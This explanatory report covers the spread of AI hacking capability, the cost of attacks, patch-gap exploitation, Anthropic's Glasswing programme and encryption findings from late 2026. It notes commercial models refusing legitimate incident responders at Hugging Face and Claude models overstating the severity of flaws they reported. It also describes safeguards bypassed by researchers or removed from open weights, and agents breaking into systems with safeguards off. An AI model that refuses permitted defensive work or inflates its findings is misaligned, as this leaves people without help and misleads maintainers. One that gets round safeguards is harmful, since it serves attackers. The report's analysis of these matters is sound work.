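Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying its rival's release as reckless. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. This finding matters less than it would for a closed model, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the safeguards away. For the same reason, better refusals from Z.ai's two-week delay would mostly protect against people who don't bother to remove them.

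On 8 December, AISI answered its own question about the spring jumps. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's newest model with the leading closed models of June on three new ranges with basic protections, such as real-time antivirus software, and concludes that the gap has "broadly held". On one range the two models effectively tied, with Kimi K3.1 Pro completing the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*.

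| Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Evidence | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | AISI's narrow tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | AISI's narrow tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | AISI's ranges | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Leading closed models | Epoch AI's index | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | AISI's new ranges | 4 months, or 5 to the release of the weights |

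CAISI (2026) also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which makes the four-month figure more credible.

Open models therefore repeated the spring jump, at about the usual speed. Closed models have since made another jump. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra solved in every completed run. OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's test results in September, so with a lag of four to seven months, an open model would match it between January and April 2027. AISI's warning applies to this forecast too, because open models may not repeat the latest jump even though they repeated the previous one.

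### What an attack costs

Open models are also cheaper. AISI used the developers' advertised prices to estimate the cost of a full 100-million-token run on a cyber range, and to compare costs on the narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Models compared | Range run | Narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

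An attacker could buy 71 range runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts would help with a task that V4-Pro sometimes completes, but not with one where it always gets stuck at the same step. Low prices help most in the early stages of an attack, such as checking thousands of companies for an unpatched server. If a gang wanted to look at every dental practice in the country before choosing Larkfield, the difference between $12.50 and 28 cents a task could determine whether it went ahead.

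Kimi K3.1 Pro is cheap and capable. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost AISI about $42, less than the hourly cost of a professional in the ARTEMIS trial. The model refused none of AISI's tasks.

### Closed models from rival developers

Capabilities can also spread without open weights. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small group, but within weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level, and anyone could use it through ChatGPT. People outside Anthropic's group had a head start over attackers using GPT-5.5 only while OpenAI's safeguards held.

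The Decoder reports that AISI's researchers took six hours to find a way round GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that it worked on every malicious hacking request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. AISI's researchers are much better at bypassing safeguards than most criminals, and OpenAI can still ban accounts it catches misusing the model. A closed model with imperfect safeguards is therefore less useful to an attacker than an open one, though it may be available months sooner.

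AISI thinks the hacking abilities of these models are a by-product of general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, a developer could not easily build a good programming assistant without them, which supports the premise that the capability will arrive anyway. But Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 specifically on hacking tasks, so deliberate choices can still make the capability arrive sooner.

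Comparing models one by one also leaves out the software around them. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers without Mythos could already find many of the flaws it found, and that the security company Aisle claimed better results than Mythos in several tests. A well-organised group with an older model may be more capable than AISI's lag suggests.

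### How much ability attackers need

An attacker can rob a dental clinic without using the most capable AI model. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals gain more from a moderately capable model they can run privately than from a stronger one that someone else monitors. With such a model, a few people could each manage a team of hacking agents and intervene only occasionally.

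In September 2025, GTG-1002 broke into real companies with a version of Claude older than Opus 4.5. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.5 on AISI's ranges, so a similar group could now probably run a similar campaign on its own machines. Besides removing a safeguard, this would leave no developer able to notice the group or warn its victims, as Anthropic did.

A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from criminals an "unwinnable battle" and says governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. The evidence on lag supports the advice to prepare more than the claim that restrictions are futile. Restrictions have given defenders roughly five months each time, which is long enough to patch a great deal of software if they do the work.

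### From patch to attack

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Before the patch is released, they may have to search millions of lines of code without knowing whether a flaw exists. The patch changes a few of those lines, revealing which part was unsafe and often why. In open-source projects, the corrected code may be public for days before the update reaches users. During this period, known as the patch gap, attackers can study the fix while users are still unprotected.

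Until recently, few attackers had the skill or time to exploit this gap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested for Epoch AI whether GLM-5.3 could do it for attackers. For each of six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October, they gave the model only the information available at release. It produced a working attack on all six. Each attack would have copied a file from the computer of a user who merely visited a prepared web page. Each cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

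The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox project, including early experiments and a realistic test environment. A criminal would also bear some of these costs, but could spread them over later attacks. The six successes also overlap, because the attacks on the most recent versions relied on the same second flaw, which nobody had published. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed it on 27 October after the researchers reported it, and future attacks of this kind should be harder. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, but the researchers don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from a better model.

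Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If a fix is public for a full week before users get it, and an attacker needs 48 hours to exploit it, users are exposed for five days. Halving the attacker's time would add only one day of exposure, while halving the delay before users get the fix would remove three and a half. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. This would help less with commercial software than it seems, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out what a Windows update fixed without seeing the source code.

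### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A much larger test of this race came on 21 October, when the developers of PHP issued emergency patches for two critical flaws. PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026) reports that security researchers found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. The flaws, soon known as PHP2Shell, allowed an attacker to run programs on a web server without logging in.

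News of the flaws leaked early. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports attempts to exploit them from 17 October, four days before the patches were released, so those attackers had either heard about the flaws or found them independently. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

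Attackers had almost no success in the first few days, despite many attempts. Constantin (2026) reported on 22 October, in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed, although Japanese banks had gone offline. Greig (2026) found, in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*, that most published exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. The security company Sophos reported a successful attack and then retracted the report.

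The first confirmed successes were on decoy servers, which researchers leave open to attack so they can watch what attackers do. Red Code's *PHP2Shell security flaws now sucessfully exploited in the wild* (2026) described one on 26 October, on a decoy run by the researcher Adel Karimi. The same day, the American cybersecurity agency CISA added both flaws to its list of flaws known to have been exploited. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reported that there was still no sign of mass exploitation. CrowdSec, which pools attack data from its users, had seen 1,187 internet addresses try to exploit the flaws by 25 October, with a steady 130 or so new ones each day.

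Two days later the first attacks succeeded on sensors belonging to GreyNoise, another monitoring company. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counts 209,276 attempts by 28 October and two successes, both from the same address. That is about one success per 100,000 attempts, but the rate is low mostly because so many people were using exploits that didn't work. Once a reliable exploit is available, an attacker can use it on every vulnerable server.

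The first confirmed successful attack came five days after the patches, and attackers had begun trying four days before it. GLM-5.3 needed at most two days for each Firefox version. AI evidently does not make every patched flaw quick to exploit, though these accounts don't establish how many of the PHP attackers used AI. The delay gave careful website owners time to update. It may not have helped the many servers that Arghire notes are running outdated versions of PHP, because owners who have ignored updates for years are unlikely to install one within a week.

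### More flaws found, more flaws exploited

Attackers are exploiting more vulnerabilities than they did a year ago. In its September report, Google's threat-intelligence group counted 141 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The monthly average rose by two thirds, from about 10.6 to 17.6. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, puts the growth at almost 100%, presumably by comparing different periods.

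Google attributes most of the rise to attackers quickly exploiting serious flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the report, suggested that attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches and public announcements than to have it look for unknown flaws. Google later discovered exploit_agent, which shows that at least one attacker was doing this.

AI could also have raised the count by helping defenders find more flaws. The number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. If attackers kept exploiting the same share of disclosed flaws, doubling disclosures would eventually double the number exploited, even if no attacker used AI. The additional flaws may also be unusually attractive to attackers. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that half of the flaws AI discovers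 let an attacker run programs on the victim's machine remotely.

Attackers still exploit very few of the flaws that researchers disclose. If no month had fewer disclosures than January, researchers disclosed more than 40,000 flaws in the eight months, and attackers are known to have exploited fewer than one in 280. A doubling of disclosures is therefore less alarming than it sounds, as long as defenders can tell which few flaws to patch first.

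Readers cannot tell from Google's count which flaws attackers exploited with AI and which they would have exploited anyway, because an exploit seldom shows who or what wrote it. The count also ends in August, within days of the release of GLM-5.3's weights and about a month after the planned release of Kimi K3's. Almost all of the increase came before attackers could download either model.

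## Early access for defenders, and what it has fixed

In April 2026, Anthropic gave organisations that maintain widely used software early access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, while withholding it from the public. Anthropic judged the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and wanted these organisations to repair their code before attackers had anything similar. The programme, Project Glasswing, is the closest thing so far to a field trial of the argument for testing early. It mainly tests the third premise, that defenders who are warned can fix vulnerabilities in time.

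### How Project Glasswing works

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for running the model and gave $4 million in cash to open-source organisations.

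The partners run the model on their own software and fix what they find. Anthropic also scans open-source projects, more than 1,000 by May, and reports flaws privately to the people who maintain the code, often volunteers. Normally, one of six outside security firms first reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes the report. Maintainers then usually have 90 days to release a patch before Anthropic publishes the details. If they finish early, Anthropic usually publishes about 45 days after the patch.

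In the meantime, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding. Anyone can later check the full details against the fingerprint (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). A match proves that Anthropic wrote the finding before it published the fingerprint, but not that the flaw is real.

One of the first flaws the model found had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Ozment and Schechter had found that OpenBSD was slowly running out of undiscovered flaws, but people had still missed this one. Rescorla's reasoning implies that fixing a flaw does little good if attackers would also have missed it. Fixing it does much more good if attackers will soon have a model that can find it too, as Anthropic expected.

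### Access since April

On 2 June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

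In August, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, through security products. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* describes products that run the model in the background and return only a defined result, such as a list of suggested patches. Someone who stole a login to such a product would have a hard time using it to attack anyone.

Since October, vetted users have had three tiers of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* calls Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Individuals can get only Defense access. Anthropic and the US government together review every applicant for Specialized access, and Anthropic moves existing Glasswing members into that tier. An approved company can also apply to use the models on its customers' systems, if its own staff operate the models. This is the most likely way for Larkfield Dental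 to benefit directly, through whoever it pays to look after its computers.

### From finding to patch

Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the programme had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in its first month. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them that severe. But outsiders can't tell how many of the partners' flaws are now fixed. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that they can measure only the fixes to open-source software, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own software without reporting to Anthropic's public record.

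Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of flaws of every severity in open-source software. Openwall's security mailing list (2026) preserves some of the figures from May.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | | 3,635 |
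| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | Not known | Not known |

Review and patching are now the slowest steps in fixing the flaws that AI models find. By November, outside firms had reviewed about one in six of the possible flaws, and maintainers had patched about one in eight of those reported to them. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said the company was "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check what its models had found.

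The firms confirm 94% of what they review, which makes it tempting to skip the review. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The other 1,862 went through outside review first, although the firms had confirmed more than three times that many flaws. Some of the confirmed flaws that went unreported are duplicates, but Anthropic says it also has many others it has not had the capacity to report.

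Between May and November, maintainers patched about three of the reported flaws a day. At that pace, they would need almost four years to patch the 4,458 still open, though this overstates the time needed because some of the reports are wrong or trivial and many had only just arrived. Open-weight models usually lag the leading models by four to seven months, which is still far too little time to patch the remaining flaws.

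Defenders' head start ended around the end of August, when anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model whose ability to build exploits Anthropic compared to that of Mythos Preview. In early September, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic was reporting 421 patched flaws out of 26,153 possible ones in the open-source projects it had scanned. Fewer than 2% of the possible flaws had therefore been fixed at about the time the head start ended.

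Companies repairing their own code did much better. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that Anthropic sells to the public, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes this to companies being able to change their own code, while an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer. If that is right, adding maintainers would speed up open-source repairs much more than a better model would.

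### What the reports cost maintainers

Maintainers were already short of time when the programme began. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* said they had never faced more stress, partly because of the number of AI-written bug reports. By May, some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch.

The best account of what the reports are like to receive comes from Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a program for transferring data that many other programs rely on. In late October, curl joined a new Anthropic service that sends its findings to maintainers without human review. On 5 November, Anthropic reported 45 vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, records what the maintainers made of them:

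| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not even a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Following the advice in the last of these would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Still, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, close to the 94% that outside firms confirm elsewhere. Most reports can therefore be about real problems even when few describe vulnerabilities worth an urgent patch. Curl is unusually well tested and recently adopted a stricter definition of a vulnerability, so other projects may find more vulnerabilities that matter.

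Stenberg called the reports high in quality but said they described bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. They were also too long, and although many included a suggested patch, people usually had to work out the fix themselves. Eleven of the bugs were still open when he wrote, and he said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

Exaggerated severity ratings make the bottleneck worse, because a maintainer with 45 reports and little time needs the ratings to decide which to read first. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

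Duplicate reports also waste time. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) writes that Anthropic had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unverified reports by October. The November count is lower, at 3,225, because Anthropic had since discovered that many of its reported findings duplicated each other.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the page for the service that curl joined, says that reports already overwhelm many projects and recommends the service only to those that can keep up. This is a reasonable way to avoid overloading volunteers, but the projects with the least spare time, which may have the most unfixed flaws, will get their warnings last.

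Other programmes have had a larger share of their findings fixed than Glasswing's 12%. The security company Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs reported to 70 open-source projects. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of them (23%), and another 213 fixes were awaiting a decision. Cornelißen, who runs a much smaller project that checks every finding before reporting it, says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The projects and flaws differ too much for a strict comparison, but both results suggest that extra work before reporting a bug saves time afterwards.

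Money could help if it reaches the people who review patches. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund to address the patching bottleneck, and TNW (2026) lists patching widely used projects among the fund's purposes. But the fund pays in credits for using Claude, as did the original $100 million, so it can pay for drafting a patch but not for a volunteer's time to review it. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, drew a similar lesson from October's PHP flaws in *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), arguing that fixes are only the beginning and that shared software needs sustained investment.

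### From patch to installation

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers have released a fix, and warns that users may not have installed it. Nobody has published an installation rate for the 629 patches. A company that installed 40% of the patches for the software it used, as in the invented head-start example, would have fixed about 5% of the reported flaws in that software.

A fix can also exist before users can install it. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses research into flaws that developers have fixed in a project's main code but not in a released version. Users of that version may be fully up to date and still vulnerable. Bressers notes that these gaps used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find.

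Secrecy gives maintainers less protection than it used to. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. Maintainers who take the full 90 days to release a fix risk such a clue getting out first. According to a joint industry report quoted by CyberScoop, organisations that install the patches are also "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

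### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI chose to release its models widely and relax their safeguards for people who verify their identity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot programme for this in February, with $10 million in credits, a tenth of what Anthropic offered two months later. In April, OpenAI said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026).

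OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out the levels of access as of May:

| Level | Intended use |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General work, with the standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Most defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and checking patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised break-in tests, for a smaller group under stricter checks |

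If a user asks for a demonstration of a published flaw, the standard model refuses and suggests safer ways to check for it. With Trusted Access, the model writes the demonstration but won't run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber will also run it against a live system. Safeguards on verified accounts still block malicious work such as stealing passwords or breaking into other people's systems.

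The two programmes give defenders different advantages over attackers. Glasswing's partners had a model that nobody else could use. OpenAI's verified defenders have roughly the same model as the public, because OpenAI trained the first GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable. Their advantage lasts only as long as the public model's safeguards hold, and AISI's researchers bypassed an early version of them in six hours. But OpenAI's programme is open to far more defenders. Since June, approved security vendors have also been able to build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into the products they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), so their customers can benefit without applying.

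OpenAI's results are harder to judge because its May announcement gives no count of flaws found, reported or patched. It says that early users had confirmed serious vulnerabilities, and it promises details later. Anthropic's figures may be unflattering, but outsiders can use them to see where the work stalls.

### Proofs instead of patches

Formal verification tries to rule out a whole class of flaws at once, whereas a patch fixes only one. It does this by proving mathematically that a program has some property whatever input it receives, such as never reading memory it shouldn't. A computer checks each step of the proof, so a volunteer doesn't have to judge whether the argument is sound, as they must with a bug report. Somebody still has to judge whether the proven property is the right one.

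Formal verification is an old method, but it has been too expensive for most software. AI may make it cheaper, since a model can write the proof and a computer check will catch any mistakes in it. According to TNW, Anthropic's August fund is also meant for designs that close whole classes of attack, which could include formal verification.

Each proof covers only what it states. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size would not cover larger inputs or other kinds of mistake.

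Stenberg reckons that a language designed to prevent memory errors would probably have avoided 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl's maintainers had confirmed in 2026 by November. A proof that curl had no memory errors would presumably have prevented about the same number, leaving about 67. Memory errors could account for a much larger share of the vulnerabilities in older programs that handle memory less carefully. A proof about Larkfield's booking software would not stop an intruder who had an employee's password.

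### Whether access favours large companies

Most of Glasswing's first partners were among the world's largest technology companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that other organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Stenberg signed a contract for access and heard nothing for weeks, according to a passage quoted by Sethi, in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. Someone with access eventually offered to scan curl instead.

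There is a good case for giving large companies access first. One repair to Windows or Firefox protects many people, and each additional organisation with direct access is another place where a criminal could steal that access.

This works less well for small suppliers. If a dozen people write Larkfield's booking software, their company is too small to be an obvious Glasswing partner, and if the code isn't open source, Anthropic's free scans don't cover it. The company could pay for a scanning product or apply for the lowest tier of access, but someone there has to know these options exist and have time to act on the results.

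### Marketing and the disputed count

Stenberg (2026) reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, and that the maintainers agreed with one. In May, he called the model's launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". In June, Schneier (2026) accepted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the model was finding flaws, some of them dangerous, but objected that hardly any had a patch and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details.

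On 9 November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) went further, counting only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September, against nearly 12,000 new findings. But VulnCheck took its count from the status field in Anthropic's list of individual findings. As Cornelißen noted, Anthropic's summary figure for patched flaws was 629. That figure had risen by 208 since early September, so fixes were slow but had not stopped. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has its own reasons to want attention, though Anthropic invites such criticism by publishing two figures that look as if they should match.

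The strongest evidence that the launch was more than marketing comes from outside Anthropic. AISI found that Mythos Preview could carry out complete attacks on a simulated network, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Even if the model is as good as Anthropic said, the programme may have fixed much less than the launch led people to expect.

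### Attacks that did not happen

Glasswing exists to prevent attacks, but nobody knows how many it has prevented. A company that patches a flaw and is never attacked through it might have been safe without the patch.

VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. It took this as a sign that the flaws were not very dangerous, but a programme that fixed dangerous flaws before attackers found them would produce the same low number. The rate of one in 221 is also not far from the rate for all flaws disclosed between January and August, which was below one in 280, and two cases are too few to make the difference meaningful.

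Anthropic's records give some evidence of how often flaws are rediscovered, a rate used in Rescorla's formula. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so someone else had presumably found them first. Anthropic listed 202 findings as fixed at the time. If those include the 18, about 9% were rediscoveries, similar to the rates researchers measured for human searchers. The true rate is probably higher, because this count doesn't include flaws found only by attackers, who don't submit patches.

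Anthropic could measure how many attacks early scanning prevents by choosing at random which projects to scan first, then comparing attacks on those projects with attacks on the ones still waiting. It can't scan every project at once, so this wouldn't require leaving known flaws unpatched for the sake of an experiment, which would be indefensible. The comparison might need thousands of projects because exploited flaws are so rare. The best available comparison comes from Mozilla, where Mythos Preview led to more than ten times as many fixes in Firefox 150 as Opus 4.6 had in Firefox 148. A better model helped a well-staffed team fix more flaws, but there is no way to tell how many of the extra flaws attackers would have used.

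### Defenders whom safeguards block

Safeguards meant to stop attackers also hinder some defenders. When OpenAI launched Trusted Access, it conceded that its restrictions had caused friction for people working in good faith. Anthropic warns that its public models may interrupt users who are analyzing malware or checking whether an exploit works.

In July, Hugging Face staff were investigating an intrusion by what turned out to be OpenAI's agents. They wanted an AI model to go through the record of the attack, which meant submitting real attack commands and stolen login details. Hugging Face reported that the commercial models they tried first refused because the safeguards could not tell an incident responder from an attacker. The agents that had broken in were running with such safeguards switched off.

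The staff turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own machines. It was more useful for this job than a stronger model that refused to help, and it helped them finish in hours what would usually have taken days. None of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left the company.

Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards. Developers have responded with verification programmes, which can work if a defender applies early enough. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within seven business days, but OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need it. Larkfield has nobody to do that, so it would depend on its contractor having done it.

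## Models and findings held back so that defenders can prepare

Project Glasswing follows a custom called coordinated disclosure when it reports bugs to open-source maintainers. The person who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it, gives them time to release a patch, and then publishes the details. A deadline makes it harder for the software's maker to ignore the report. Publication lets others check the claim and learn whether they need the patch.

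Holding back a finding works best when one maker controls the software and can repair it within months. No single maker can repair a flaw in the mathematics of an encryption standard. Thousands of companies build the standard into their products, and each has to replace it with a different one, which can take years. The NSA (2026), the American agency that breaks foreign codes and protects the government's secrets, warns that some devices may be impossible to update after purchase, so their owners may need new hardware.

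Replacing the encryption also comes too late for some data. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can. If somebody had intercepted and stored Larkfield's patient records last year, new encryption would not protect those copies.

Disclosure is harder still when an AI model finds the flaw, because anyone with a similar model may be able to find it too. A human researcher can keep a discovery secret by not talking about it, but a model's developer has to control access to the model as well as to the finding.

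### The encryption findings of December 2026

Much of today's encryption depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so NIST has issued post-quantum standards, which rely on different problems.

On 2 December, the NSA announced that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the discoveries were theirs. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

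The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had planned to move to those standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Both are adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

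In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Axios reported that Google had also told the government about faster-than-expected progress, though to a lesser extent. None of the companies had broken the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If two or three developers reached similar results within months, others may not be far behind. The joint statement leaves open whether Anthropic and OpenAI found the same weaknesses, so it isn't clear how strong this evidence of rediscovery is.

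Anthropic has published cryptographic findings that it thought put nobody at risk. In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and one on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. This is a sensible way to decide what to publish, but it means that when the company withholds a finding, attackers learn there is something worth looking for.

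### What outsiders can check

Other people can check a complete attack by running it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the finders of the HAWK attack could share their code so that anyone could confirm that it recovers secret keys. An attack that only makes a cipher somewhat easier to break is harder to check, though a computer-checked proof can help if experts confirm that it proves the right statement.

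Outsiders have only official statements about the December findings. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, as saying that the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid". This confirmation from a second government is useful, but the NCSC learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, so it may be relying partly on their assessment.

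The official warnings are also hard to compare. The NSA wrote of "a significant threat", while its joint statement with two other US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. The NSA's phrase covered quantum computers as well as the new discoveries, and its notice was for people who guard national secrets. A weakness could be serious for them without endangering anyone's bank account this year. Whitehouse likewise expected the threat to remain a national security issue, beyond the reach of criminals.

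Anthropic and OpenAI are paying to change their encryption years ahead of plan, which suggests that they take the findings seriously. The NCSC has kept its target of moving Britain's highest-priority systems to new encryption by the end of 2030. It has to plan for far more organisations, so the different timetables don't necessarily reflect different views of the danger.

The companies could let outsiders check more later without revealing anything now. Anthropic already publishes cryptographic fingerprints of unpatched software flaws, and it could do the same here to prove afterwards what it knew in December. To show now that the weaknesses are real, the companies could ask independent cryptographers to give them a code to break. But that would reveal which algorithm was weak, and the companies may not yet have enough computing power to break the code.

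### Bitcoin and partial disclosure

Bitcoin owners authorise payments with digital signatures based on the mathematics of elliptic curves. The joint statement does not say whether the findings affect these signatures. The Rupture Brief reports that bitcoin rose about 3%, from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, around the time of the statement and lost that gain by mid-afternoon. Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the week's earlier warnings had already unsettled cryptocurrency markets.

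Most traders know no more about the findings than anyone else, so these price movements are not evidence of whether bitcoin's signatures are safe. They do show a drawback of partial disclosure. When a warning does not name an algorithm, people who rely on any of the likely candidates have reason to worry, and the few who know which one it is could profit by trading on that knowledge. The companies reduced the uncertainty by ruling out NIST's post-quantum standards. Ruling out more systems would reassure more people, but it would also leave attackers with fewer systems to search.

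### Whether to pause the research

On 3 December, The New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's summary, the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. The NSA then disputed these reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The joint statement did not mention a pause.

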